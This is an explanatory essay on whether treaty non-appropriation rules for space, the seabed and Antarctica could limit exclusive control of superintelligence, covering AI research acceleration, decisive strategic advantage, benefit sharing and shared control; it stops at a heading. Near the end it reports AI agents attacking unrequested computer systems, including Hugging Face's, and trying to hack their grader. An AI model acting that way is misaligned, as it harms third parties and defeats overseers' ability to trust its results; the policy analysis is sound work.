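# Could a non-appropriation principle constrain control over superintelligent systems?

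## What does a non-appropriation principle forbid?

A non-appropriation principle is a rule that nobody within its scope may acquire title to, or exclusive control over, a given thing or domain. Two prominent examples in international law are a 1967 rule for outer space, including the Moon, and a 1982 rule for the deep seabed, the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. Both cover places that existed long before anyone could reach them. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks, would instead be built by a particular company or government, which would hold it from the start. Whether a similar rule could keep the builder from holding exclusive control depends first on what such rules forbid, and the two existing rules differ considerably on this.

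### The two wordings

Article II of the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1967), usually called the Outer Space Treaty, prohibits "national appropriation" of outer space and celestial bodies, whether "by claim of sovereignty", through "use or occupation", or "by any other means". The treaty does not define appropriation, and the word "national" leaves room for argument about whether the ban covers companies.

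The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) governs the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which it calls "the Area", in a section titled *Principles Governing the Area*. Article 136 reads, "The Area and its resources are the common heritage of mankind." Article 137 bars states from claiming or exercising sovereignty there and adds, "nor shall any State or natural or juridical person appropriate any part thereof". A natural person is a human being, and a juridical person is a company or other body that can hold legal rights. The article also denies recognition to any such claim and vests all rights in the resources in mankind as a whole, with the International Seabed Authority acting on mankind's behalf. Minerals can become private property once someone has brought them up, but only under the Authority's rules. The Outer Space Treaty has no counterpart to the Authority and no provision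 on minerals.

### Four rules in one fishing ground

The phrase "non-appropriation" can cover four separate rules: a ban on sovereignty, a ban on private title, a ban on exclusive control, and a duty to share management or benefits. A rich fishing ground on the high seas, for example, can be subject to some of these rules but not others.

Under Article 89 of the same sea convention (UNCLOS), no state can validly bring any part of the high seas under its sovereignty. That does not settle whether a person or firm could own what is in the water. Su (2022), in *Legal status of abiotic resources in outer space*, points out that the convention does not explicitly ban property claims to fish that are still in the sea. Su infers a ban from Article 87, which gives all states the freedom to fish, because that freedom would be worthless if someone could own the fish in advance. The inference seems right,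 but Su needs it only because a ban on sovereignty does not by itself ban ownership.

Exclusive control is the power of one actor to decide how a thing is used and to shut all others out of that decision, whether or not it has legal title. It can survive a ban on title perfectly well. Schlager and Ostrom, in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (1992), split property in a fishery into five rights:

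- access, the right to enter;
- withdrawal, the right to take fish;
- management, the right to set the rules of use;
- exclusion, the right to decide who may enter;
- alienation, the right to sell or lease management or exclusion.

People often hold some of these rights without the rest. On the Indian island of Jambudwip, net fishers made their own rules about who could set a net where, but had no authority to keep newcomers out. In Turkey, a fishers' co-operative leased a coastal lagoon from the government. Its members could not sell or lease their rights of management and exclusion, so in Schlager and Ostrom's terms they were "proprietors", not owners. They still patrolled the boundary and chased off or caught intruders, including three boats in 1983. A rule against private ownership would not have stopped them from excluding those boats.

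Open access also does not create a duty to share. If every fleet may fish the same ground and keep its catch, a country without boats gets nothing. States must cooperate on conservation in high-seas fishing, in many areas through regional fisheries organisations (Ásmundsson 2016), but agreeing on how much each fleet may catch does not require them to divide the proceeds.

Benefit sharing is a duty to pass on part of the revenue, access or knowledge gained from a resource to those who did not develop it. This duty can also exist on its own. Suppose one fleet held the whole fishing ground and paid a tenth of its revenue to the rest of the world. It would fully meet a benefit-sharing duty while still making every decision about the ground.

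The two treaties cover the four rules unevenly:

| Rule | Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Seabed articles of UNCLOS, as adopted in 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| No sovereignty | Yes (Article II) | Yes (Article 137) |
| No private title | Not in so many words; the majority view infers it | Yes, for the seabed itself (Article 137) |
| No exclusive control | In part: free access to all areas (Article I) and visits to stations (Article XII), with protection for existing operations | In part: rights in recovered minerals only under the convention's rules (Article 137); safety zones must not block shipping (Article 147) |
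| Duty to share | Exploration and use for the benefit of all countries (Article I); information on results, as far as practicable (Article XI) | Financial and other economic benefits (Article 140); promotion of technology transfer (Article 144) |

### Companies and the word "national"

In 1980 an entrepreneur registered a claim to the Moon with local authorities and went on to sell plots. He argued that Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars only "national" appropriation, meaning appropriation by a state, so private appropriation must be lawful. *Surreal Estate* (von der Dunk, Back-Impallomeni and colleagues, 2004) replies that Article VI makes each state responsible for its "national activities" in space, including those of non-governmental entities, which need the state's authorisation and continuing supervision. It is hard to see why "national" should cover private actors in Article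 VI but not in Article II.

The board of the International Institute of Space Law (IISL) argues more briefly that private ownership of land requires a sovereign with the power to grant title, and the Moon has none. Four IISL directors wrote *Surreal Estate*, so the two opinions are not really independent, but other sources support the same conclusion. Hobe and de Man (2017) cite the jurist Manfred Lachs for the reading that "national appropriation" includes private property rights, and The Space Review describes the ban on property in celestial bodies as the majority view.

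The IISL's argument applies only where no state is sovereign. A data centre stands on some state's territory, and that state can grant title to what is inside. So an AI rule meant to bind firms would have to mention firms explicitly, as Article 137 does.

### Control without a claim

The space rule is weaker against exclusive control. *The Peaks of Eternal Light* (Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski, 2016) uses a thought experiment to show why. A few ridges near the lunar poles get sunlight almost all the time, which makes them the best places on the Moon for solar power. Together they cover about one square kilometre. In the thought experiment, a country lays a wire at least 100 metres long along one of these ridges, as a radio telescope for watching the Sun without interruption. Electrical equipment nearby would ruin the data, and a visiting rover might knock over the posts that hold up the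 wire.

Article XII opens installations on the Moon to representatives of other states, but visitors must take precautions "to avoid interference with normal operations". Any visit would interfere with this telescope, so its operator can ask others to respect the treaty and stay away. Without having to claim sovereignty or title, the operator ends up with "everything that matters in terms of appropriation and effective control".

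A strict reader could answer that this is appropriation through use or occupation, which Article II expressly forbids. Elvis and colleagues accept that the point is arguable, and claim only that the treaty is indeterminate on it and provides no way to settle the dispute. Nelson and Schuman (2026), in *Return to the Moon*, reach a similar conclusion from other articles of the treaty. Article VIII leaves a state with jurisdiction and control over the objects it lands, and Article IX requires consultation before activities that might harmfully interfere with someone else's. Since the treaty was plainly written with surface stations in mind, they conclude that occupying a site cannot in itself amount to appropriation. They call it an open question how long a state could stay before its occupation became appropriation.

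States also disagree about whether the ban on appropriation in space covers extracted resources. Signatories of NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020), a set of political commitments on civil space exploration, affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". Su also thinks the prohibition does not cover extraction, but Russia holds that nobody can own lunar material even after extraction. A ban on appropriating a thing may therefore still allow people to appropriate its products unless the drafters address those separately. For AI, the products would be whatever the system discovers, designs or earns.

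### Unowned, open to all, common heritage

Lawyers distinguish several ways a thing can lack an owner, and the older terms for them are Latin. *Res nullius* is a thing nobody owns yet, so the first taker can become its owner, as a fisher does with a netted fish. *Res communis* is a thing everyone may use but nobody may take for themselves, so it remains permanently unowned.

Common heritage of mankind is a stronger status that adds shared management and benefits to the ban on appropriation. Bird (2025), in *Can Space Resources and Common Heritage Be Successful Intertwined?*, records that by 1969 the UN committee on the seabed had found both Latin terms of very little help. The General Assembly declared the seabed and its resources common heritage in 1970, and the 1982 convention kept the phrase. The Outer Space Treaty uses a similar phrase with a weaker meaning, "the province of all mankind",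 which applies to the exploration and use of space rather than to the seabed and its minerals. As Bird reads it, "province" obliges states to share findings and information, while "common heritage" obliges them to share something material.

Two related terms can cause confusion. Global commons are domains outside every state's jurisdiction, such as the high seas and outer space. The term describes where a domain lies but doesn't specify what anyone may do there. Su cites a distinction between its use in military contexts, where it enables action, and in economic ones, where it constrains action. "Common property" is more confusing because, as Schlager and Ostrom complain, economists apply it to property owned by a government, by a community or by no one. McKean uses it for institutions through which people cooperate in using, managing and sometimes owning a natural resource. Such a group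 can share everything among its members and still exclude outsiders, as the Turkish co-operative did. A handful of governments sharing one AI system could also exclude everyone else.

Economists also consider whether a good is rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others, and whether it is excludable, meaning that its holder can feasibly keep others from using it. Fish on the high seas are rivalrous, but it is hard to keep others from catching them. A sunlit lunar ridge is also rivalrous, and a single wire is enough to keep others off it. A ban on exclusive control matters most where exclusion is easy.

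### The AI terms

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. The two parts of such a system that matter here are its weights and its compute. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. Compute is the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. Weights are non-rivalrous, since copying them takes nothing from the original, but a company can exclude others by keeping them secret. Compute is both rivalrous and excludable, since a chip that is busy with one job is unavailable for another, and its owner can restrict access to the building that houses it.

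In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies: Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4). The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models. The best models whose weights anyone can download are Chinese and some months behind.

The space rule leaves all of this alone. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, a lander or station still belongs to its owner after it reaches the Moon, even though nobody can own the ground beneath it. An AI system is more like the lander than the ground. Its chips also sit within a state's borders rather than in a global commons, so a ban on new claims of sovereignty would have nothing to prohibit. A ban on title could leave the system's operator like the telescope's owner, with complete control but no deed. The operator could also meet a duty to share revenue and still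 make every decision. A ban on sovereignty, a ban on private title, a ban on exclusive control, and a duty to share management or benefits therefore have to be considered separately, to see which could bind a state or firm that controls a superintelligent system.

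## Why forbid exclusive control of superintelligence at all?

A company that invents a better drug or a faster chip usually controls it exclusively for a while, and most legal systems protect that control. The case for treating superintelligence differently rests largely on the prediction that whoever builds it first could overrule everyone else, including the governments that would normally restrain a monopolist.

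Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out this prediction step by step. It begins with the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. By default, the project's governing board will decide what the system obeys and what happens when its written instructions are unclear, so the board will control this system and its successors. Because AGI can also do AI research, it speeds up the development of better AI. If the speed-up is large enough, the project soon has superintelligence while its rivals do not.

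A project with exclusive control of superintelligence might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, or stop anyone else from developing the same technology. Researchers call this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. The project would give power away, for example by publishing the weights, only if it chose to.

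Forethought presents this as one possibility among several. Progress could hit bottlenecks, or competitors could catch up before the lead mattered. How far the leader gets depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how much of it happens inside one project.

### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

There is now some evidence for the speed-up. A small team from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's performance data, staffing and compute, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026)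 that the estimate of the pace is loose. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to go public.

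Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the doubling is real, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Testing new algorithms also takes compute. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, guesses that the required labour speed-up is now nearer ten times, because the easier ideas are gone. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

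Other evidence points to slower progress. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed 46% of multi-hour research tasks unaided but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models). In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but warns that research has many potential bottlenecks.

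A faster pace also does not automatically widen the lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If all of them sped up together, those gaps could stay the same length, but each month would represent more progress. At double the pace, a three-month lead would represent as much progress as a six-month lead did before. The gaps would lengthen if the leader did its research with a system that its rivals could not use.

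### How a lead in output could grow

A country that led in superintelligence might not need force to dominate. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could produce so much that other countries no longer mattered, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

Economies in recent history have grown roughly exponentially, and two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. AGI might change this by letting a country spend its output on more chips and robots, which would produce more output to spend. Its growth rate would then rise as its economy got larger.

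Suppose two blocs produce 60 and 40 units a year, and each grows at a yearly rate of 0.001 times its own output. The larger bloc starts at 6% growth and the smaller at 4%. If Y₀ is a bloc's starting output, its output after t years is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − 0.001 × Y₀ × t).

| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share | Its share if both grow exponentially at the same rate |
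|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 60% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 60% |

By year 15 the larger bloc is growing at 60% a year and the smaller at 10%. The formula would make the larger bloc's output infinite before year 17, so it can only apply before physical limits take hold. The result also requires that the blocs do not trade or copy each other's technology, and that growth accelerates with size.

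Trade removes the divergence. If the blocs trade so freely that they form one economy, both grow at a rate of 0.001 times their combined output, and the larger bloc's share stays at 60%. For a while, the larger bloc also produces more than it would on its own, with 120 units after five years compared with 86. To outgrow the others, it would therefore have to give up that extra output.

It also requires the leader to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks AI could lift it past half, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half. No country can make advanced chips alone, so a sudden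 end to trade would hurt everyone, but a leader could withdraw from trade gradually.

Copying is harder to prevent. If it lets the smaller bloc close half the gap between its growth rate and the leader's, the leader's share after 15 years is about 72% instead of 86%. If it closes the whole gap, the share stays at 60%. Davidson finds this the most convincing objection. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training techniques that American companies had developed, and anyone who buys access to a model can train another on its outputs. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems' labour to manufacturers abroad. If they sold it to German manufacturers, for example, the new machines would be in Germany. Davidson concludes that only a large and well-coordinated effort could keep the technology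 from spreading. A bloc of allies, or a small group that had seized power, might attempt this by extending today's export controls on chips.

The argument also assumes that growth will accelerate, but Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. Even if growth does accelerate, the leader will eventually reach the limits of technology, and the others can then catch up unless the leader has already taken the solar system's resources for itself.

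In the example, the larger bloc becomes dominant by refusing trade and keeping its technology to itself, not by owning anything in particular. This suggests that a non-appropriation principle would have to target that kind of exclusive control. A rule that prevented it would leave the bloc larger than its rival, but the bloc's share would stop rising.

Members of the leading bloc might want such a rule too. If 51 of 100 equal parties can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or credible commitments could prevent the second split, but a member who doubts this would have reason to oppose the first.

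A single company would find all this much harder than a country. It would need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more than half of the world's productive physical capital before a rival caught up. Davidson puts that capital at about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion and had nine months would have to double its stock every month, reaching $512 trillion. If doubling took a year, as Davidson had estimated for the period after AGI, the company would have less than $2 trillion after nine months. Davidson now considers faster doubling more plausible, but still calls the whole scenario unlikely.

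A government could also take control of the company. Forethought therefore considers a private company less likely than a government project to become a de facto world government. A principle that bound only companies would not cover government projects, the more likely case.

### The moral argument from shared risk

A second argument, based on fairness, applies even if no one achieves world domination. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) note that the transition to superintelligence could destroy humanity. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share that risk without having agreed to it. They argue that fairness therefore entitles her to a share of the benefits if things go well.

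They also argue that sharing would work as insurance. Nobody yet knows for certain who will build superintelligence, and an extra dollar matters less to people the richer they are, so most actors would benefit from agreeing in advance to share the winnings. Power is similar, in that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none, even though the expected number is one in both cases.

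Economic growth could also make sharing cheap. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size (about six doublings), 5% of its output would pay everyone $40,000 a year. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that everyone should at least have access to "a fantastically good life", and think this is compatible with sizable private returns for developers and investors.

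The argument from risk supports benefit sharing more directly than it supports a ban on exclusive control. The girl in Azerbaijan has a claim to a share, but a sole ruler could provide it. Bostrom and colleagues want at least a tiny fraction of a very rich future's resources to go to cheap, widely acceptable goods, and they note that either many influential actors or one generous ruler could bring this about. But someone who depends on a generous ruler has no remedy if the payments stop. The insurance argument about power supports a ban on exclusive control better, because it gives people a reason to want some control of their own as well as an income. Bostrom and Shulman also apply the idea to military force, holding that several stakeholders should jointly supervise and control any autonomous AI military to prevent coups.

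### The safety case for a monopoly

The strongest reason to allow exclusive control is that superintelligence may be too dangerous for several competing owners. A developer with rivals can slow down without being overtaken only while its lead lasts. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026, which Amodei called very substantial in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and wants an international agreement to provide the time. A controller with no rivals could stop for years at the most dangerous point without such an agreement, because no one would overtake it.

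A monopoly could also be easier to secure, because thieves would have fewer projects to steal the weights from. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that a single project would probably have government-grade protection and a larger security budget than any one of several competitors.

Superintelligence could also be misused. Bostrom and colleagues consider the possibility that it leads to a weapon that could destroy humanity and is cheap and easy to build. The risk would then depend heavily on how many people had access. If each of 1,000 independent holders had a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did so within a year would be about 63%. With one holder it would be 0.1%. Bostrom and colleagues therefore want some actor to have the option of taking control of the world order, or of imposing intensive surveillance,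 if nothing else would avert catastrophe.

Forethought tentatively argues against merging all Western AGI projects into one. The merged project would still be racing China, which might respond to the merger by speeding up and trying harder to steal the model weights. Competing developers also scrutinise each other's systems and have the expertise to expose a rival that has secretly made its AI loyal to one person. A monopoly could promise checks on its own power, but it could ignore them once it was powerful enough.

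The point about China does not apply to a global monopoly, which would have no rival left to provoke. The problem of broken promises gets worse, because no outside power could enforce the monopolist's promises. So the choice is partly between the danger of a reckless race and the danger of an unaccountable ruler, and nobody has reliably estimated either.

### Shared control without open access

Much of the safety case for exclusive control concerns having one decision about the pace of development and one well-guarded set of weights, but neither requires one government or company to be in charge. Suppose five governments keep the only copy of a system at a guarded site, and any new training run needs four votes. People elsewhere can use the system through an interface that blocks dangerous requests, but they cannot download it. No government has exclusive control, and the system is still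 far from open to all.

Wide access can also coexist with exclusive control. A company could publish the weights of last year's model and keep complete control of this year's, or sell access to millions of customers and reserve the right to cut off any of them. Publication is very hard to reverse, since weights cost almost nothing to copy. Bostrom and Shulman warn that where safety depends on keeping dangerous knowledge scarce, as with biological weapons, unrestricted access to advanced AI advice could pose unacceptable risks without other safeguards. This objection applies to a ban on exclusive control that requires open access, but not necessarily to one that requires shared decisions.

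Shared control also has drawbacks. Five governments may take months to agree, and Bostrom and colleagues expect that the transition could demand unusually fast and decisive action. The five governments could also use the system against everyone else. Forethought still prefers a coalition of democratic governments to a single state, partly because the first step away from one ruler matters most. Moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents 100 million people makes the number of people represented 100 million times larger, while expanding the coalition to represent all 8 billion people would make it only another 80 times larger.

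None of these arrangements would make a superintelligent system do what its controllers intend. AI researchers call a system's failure to do so misalignment, and Forethought explicitly assumes in its route to world government that developers can avoid it. If they cannot, four votes out of five would give no more real control than one company's board would have. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Different ownership alone would not have prevented this. Who controls a system affects the risk of misalignment mainly by determining how much time and care go into safety work. Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence,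 how to align superintelligent AI, so a rule adopted soon might have to govern systems that nobody could be sure of controlling.

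## Has the ban on claims held in Antarctica and outer space?

The bans on sovereignty claims in Antarctica and outer space, the two longest-running cases, have largely held. The map of Antarctic claims has hardly changed since 1959, and no state has formally claimed a celestial body. But a rule against appropriation is only tested when somebody would gain by breaking it, and for most of that time neither place had much that anyone could profitably take. When something valuable did come within reach, states usually found a way to hold it without claiming the territory.

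### Frozen claims in Antarctica

By the 1950s Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom claimed parts of Antarctica. Three of these claims overlapped on the peninsula nearest South America, and in 1952 an Argentine party there fired a machine gun over the heads of a British team trying to land. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own. All nine countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, together with Belgium, Japan and South Africa.

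States that disagreed about claims in Antarctica could agree to the Antarctic Treaty because Article IV leaves those claims unresolved. A state that joins does not give up its claim, weaken any basis it may have for a future one, or commit itself to recognising anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, no party may assert a "new claim, or enlargement of an existing claim", and no activity in Antarctica can strengthen or weaken a claim. Argentina arranged for a woman to give birth at its Esperanza base in 1978, and Chile arranged a birth in 1984, but under Article IV neither birth supports either country's claim.

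The Antarctic Treaty's freeze on territorial claims is weaker than a non-appropriation principle because the seven claimants still regard their sectors as their own territory, which is also why they could accept it. A freeze protects whoever already has something, so in a technology race it would suit the leader much better than anyone else.

Under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty, each party with a vote at the treaty's meetings may appoint observers, who can go anywhere in Antarctica at any time and inspect any station, its equipment, and any ship or aircraft loading or unloading there. They do not need the host's consent. The Outer Space Treaty allows visits to stations on the Moon only on a basis of reciprocity and after reasonable advance notice. Antarctic stations had few secrets to protect, because Article I of the Antarctic Treaty banned military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests.

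The 1959 treaty does not mention minerals. In 1988 the parties adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict controls, but Australia and France refused to ratify it, and it never came into force. In 1991 the parties instead adopted an environmental protocol that prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research. Until 2048 the voting parties can change the ban only unanimously. After that, any of them can call a review conference, but an amendment would still need ratification by every state that had a vote in 1991, and the ban stays until a binding regime for mining replaces it. However, if a conference adopts an amendment that has not come into force within three years, any party may withdraw from the protocol.

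The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Re-emergence of Common Heritage of Humankind* concludes that Antarctica is unlikely to see any mining in the coming decades. That is probably right, but the ban has so far required states and companies to give up very little, because most of the rock lies under kilometres of ice and no company had a mine to close. The exception for research is also open to dispute, because scientific surveys and oil surveys can use the same ship and instruments. In 2024 a British parliamentary committee heard evidence that Russian seismic surveys might amount to prospecting, which Russia denies.

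The parties took a different approach to resources they could already sell. Krill and toothfish are valuable and ordinary ships can reach them, and a 1980 convention limits the catch instead of banning it.

### The orbit above the equator

Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) note in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* that the Antarctic Treaty served as a model for the Outer Space Treaty. Unlike Antarctica, space had no earlier claims to freeze, and the first serious challenge to the ban there came from countries that could not launch anything into space.

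A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it seems to stand still in the sky and an antenna on the ground can point at it permanently. This geostationary orbit is the best place for many communications satellites, but it has limited room. In the 1980s American regulators settled on a spacing of two degrees between satellites that use the same frequencies, which allows 180 positions around the orbit.

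In the Bogotá Declaration of December 1976, a group of equatorial countries including Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia and Kenya claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory. They reasoned that the orbit exists only because of the Earth's gravity, so it is a natural resource of the Earth. No treaty defines where outer space begins, and they concluded that the orbit was not part of outer space and that the ban on appropriation therefore did not cover it.

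The argument about gravity is too broad, since the Earth's gravity also holds the Moon in orbit. Other governments rejected the claim and went on placing satellites above the equator without asking permission. Colombia's 1991 constitution still lists a segment of the orbit as part of the country, but this has not affected anyone's satellites. The episode is only modest evidence that the ban holds, because the states that wanted to appropriate the orbit had no means of holding it, and free access was better for the states that could have done so.

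The signatories also complained that the existing arrangement partitioned the orbit by technology and so amounted to national appropriation. This complaint is harder to dismiss, because positions went to whoever could use them first.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio, runs this arrangement. A government files a plan for a satellite at a given position and frequency, negotiates with governments that filed earlier, and normally has seven years to bring the satellite into use. Once the ITU has registered the assignment, later users must not cause harmful interference to it. The holder owns no part of space, but it has a protected right to keep broadcasting from that position, and it can often keep the position when it replaces an old satellite.

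Poorer countries won some guarantees of access to satellite orbits. The ITU's constitution calls orbits and frequencies limited natural resources and requires equitable access to them, and conferences in 1985 and 1988 reserved at least one position for every member state in certain frequency bands. A reserved position is of little use to a country that can't afford a satellite, though it can be worth money. Tonga filed for 16 positions around 1990, far more than it could use, settled for fewer after other operators objected, and leased some to satellite companies.

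So the ban on sovereignty held in the first part of space to become valuable, but it did not prevent exclusive use. This is better than a free-for-all, because an outside body registers the rights and can cancel unused ones. Lower orbits now show the same tendency. Barentine and Venkatesan report that the United States accounted for more than half of all launches to low Earth orbit in 2025 and operates a clear majority of working satellites, without claiming any of the space they pass through.

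### The Moon Agreement and the national laws

The Moon Agreement of 1979 was an attempt to settle rights to resources in advance. Article 11 makes the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind. No state, organisation or person may own the surface, the ground beneath it, or resources "in place". The parties also promise to set up an international regime to govern exploitation and share the benefits equitably, once exploitation "is about to become feasible".

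The states most likely to mine the Moon have stayed out of the Moon Agreement. It has 17 parties, none of them a major space power, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. There were 18 until Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024, a year after it gave notice. Saudi Arabia had signed the Artemis Accords in July 2022. The Accords did not require it to leave the agreement, since Australia and Mexico belong to both. But a country that hopes to take part in lunar mining has little reason to stay bound by a benefit-sharing regime that its future partners have refused.

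Under a 2015 US law, an American citizen who recovers a resource from an asteroid or elsewhere in space may "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" it, in accordance with applicable law and the country's international obligations. The law also states that the United States does not thereby assert sovereignty over, or ownership of, any celestial body. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, as did the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. A 2020 US executive order went further, stating that the United States does not view outer space "as a global commons".

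In the same year, NASA agreed to buy small quantities of lunar soil from four companies, one of which asked for a dollar. NASA would take ownership of the soil on the Moon. The amounts were trivial because NASA mainly wanted to set a precedent for a private company selling lunar material to a government.

The United States presented its position to other governments in the Artemis Accords, also of 2020. By October 2026 the Accords had 77 signatories, most recently Uzbekistan (Shaw, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*, 2026). They are not legally binding, and they do not amend the 1967 treaty or create an enforcement body (Space Daily, *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967*, 2026). China and Russia have not signed, and have their own lunar programme, which 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* describes as an effective rival to the Accords.

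The Accords also introduce safety zones, which are areas around an operation where somebody else's activity could cause harmful interference. The operator announces the zone, explains it, and coordinates with anyone who wants to enter. The zone's size should be based on accepted scientific and engineering principles, and the zone should change with the operation and end when it does. Signatories also promise to respect free access to all areas of the Moon.

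These conditions are sensible because a landing rocket throws up dust and stones at high speed, and neighbours need to know which area to avoid. But the operator draws the boundary, and the Accords give no one the power to overrule it. Barentine and Venkatesan expect the first arrivals to take the best sites for science, mining and bases, leaving latecomers to work only where they would not disturb those already there. A zone that is supposed to be temporary could last for decades if the operation inside it continues.

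### Is taking the ice the same as taking the Moon?

The treaty does not mention minerals, and lawyers disagree about whether it allows their extraction. Those who think extraction is lawful begin with Article I, which makes outer space free for "exploration and use". They argue that some uses consume the thing used, and that a right to use ice would be of little value without a right to melt it. They compare a miner to a fishing crew on the high seas, who own their catch without owning the water. They also point out that the United States and the Soviet Union each treated the lunar material they collected as their property. The Apollo missions brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil, and Soviet missions brought back about 300 grams. In 1993 Sotheby's auctioned three tiny Soviet samples, and no government objected that the seller did not own them.

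The 1979 Moon Agreement provides another argument for this side. If the 1967 treaty already prohibited ownership of resources, the agreement's drafters would hardly have needed a separate clause about it and would have had no reason to limit that clause to resources "in place".

Opponents rely on the breadth of Article II, which forbids appropriation "by any other means". They doubt that a few hundred kilograms of samples, collected mainly for research, can serve as a precedent for an industry. They also question where ownership would come from, since a government can give away only what it has. If the United States has no rights over lunar ice, it is hard to see how an act of Congress could confer them. The Stimson Center finds that the treaty's language "appears inconsistent" with national laws that let companies exploit space resources.

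Supporters answer that the 2015 act governs only how American courts treat disputes between people already subject to American law, much as a fisheries law does for catches at sea, and that it grants nothing on the Moon. This answer seems sound, but it also means that such a law is least useful in the most important disputes, because it cannot oblige a Chinese or Russian company to respect an American miner's title.

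The comparison with fishing also has a weakness. Fish move and reproduce, and two boats can work the same water, but ice in a crater stays in place and isn't replaced once mined. Suppose a company finds a crater floor with enough ice for ten years of mining. It builds a plant in the middle, announces a safety zone, and sells the ice as it comes up, without ever claiming the crater. After ten years the ice is gone, the company removes the plant, and the zone lapses, so others are free to enter again. On the supporters' reading, the company hasn't appropriated anything.

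The supporters have a somewhat stronger case on the text alone, especially since so many governments have now endorsed their reading, but the opponents better explain the rule's purpose. The Stimson Center notes that water on the Moon is concentrated near the poles, so for the most valuable resource there may be little practical difference between taking the contents and taking the place. It would be similarly hard to separate taking what an AI system produces from taking the system itself.

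Governments have not settled the matter. A working group of the UN committee on outer space published a consolidated draft of principles on space resources in September 2026. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) reports that the principles are non-binding, that the group has been refining them since March 2025, and that it planned six meetings before the committee's legal session in April 2027. In November 2026, researchers quoted in the press article *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn* (Pultarova, 2026) called for a moratorium on industrial exploitation of the Moon because they fear irreversible damage to the lunar environment.

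### States answer for their companies

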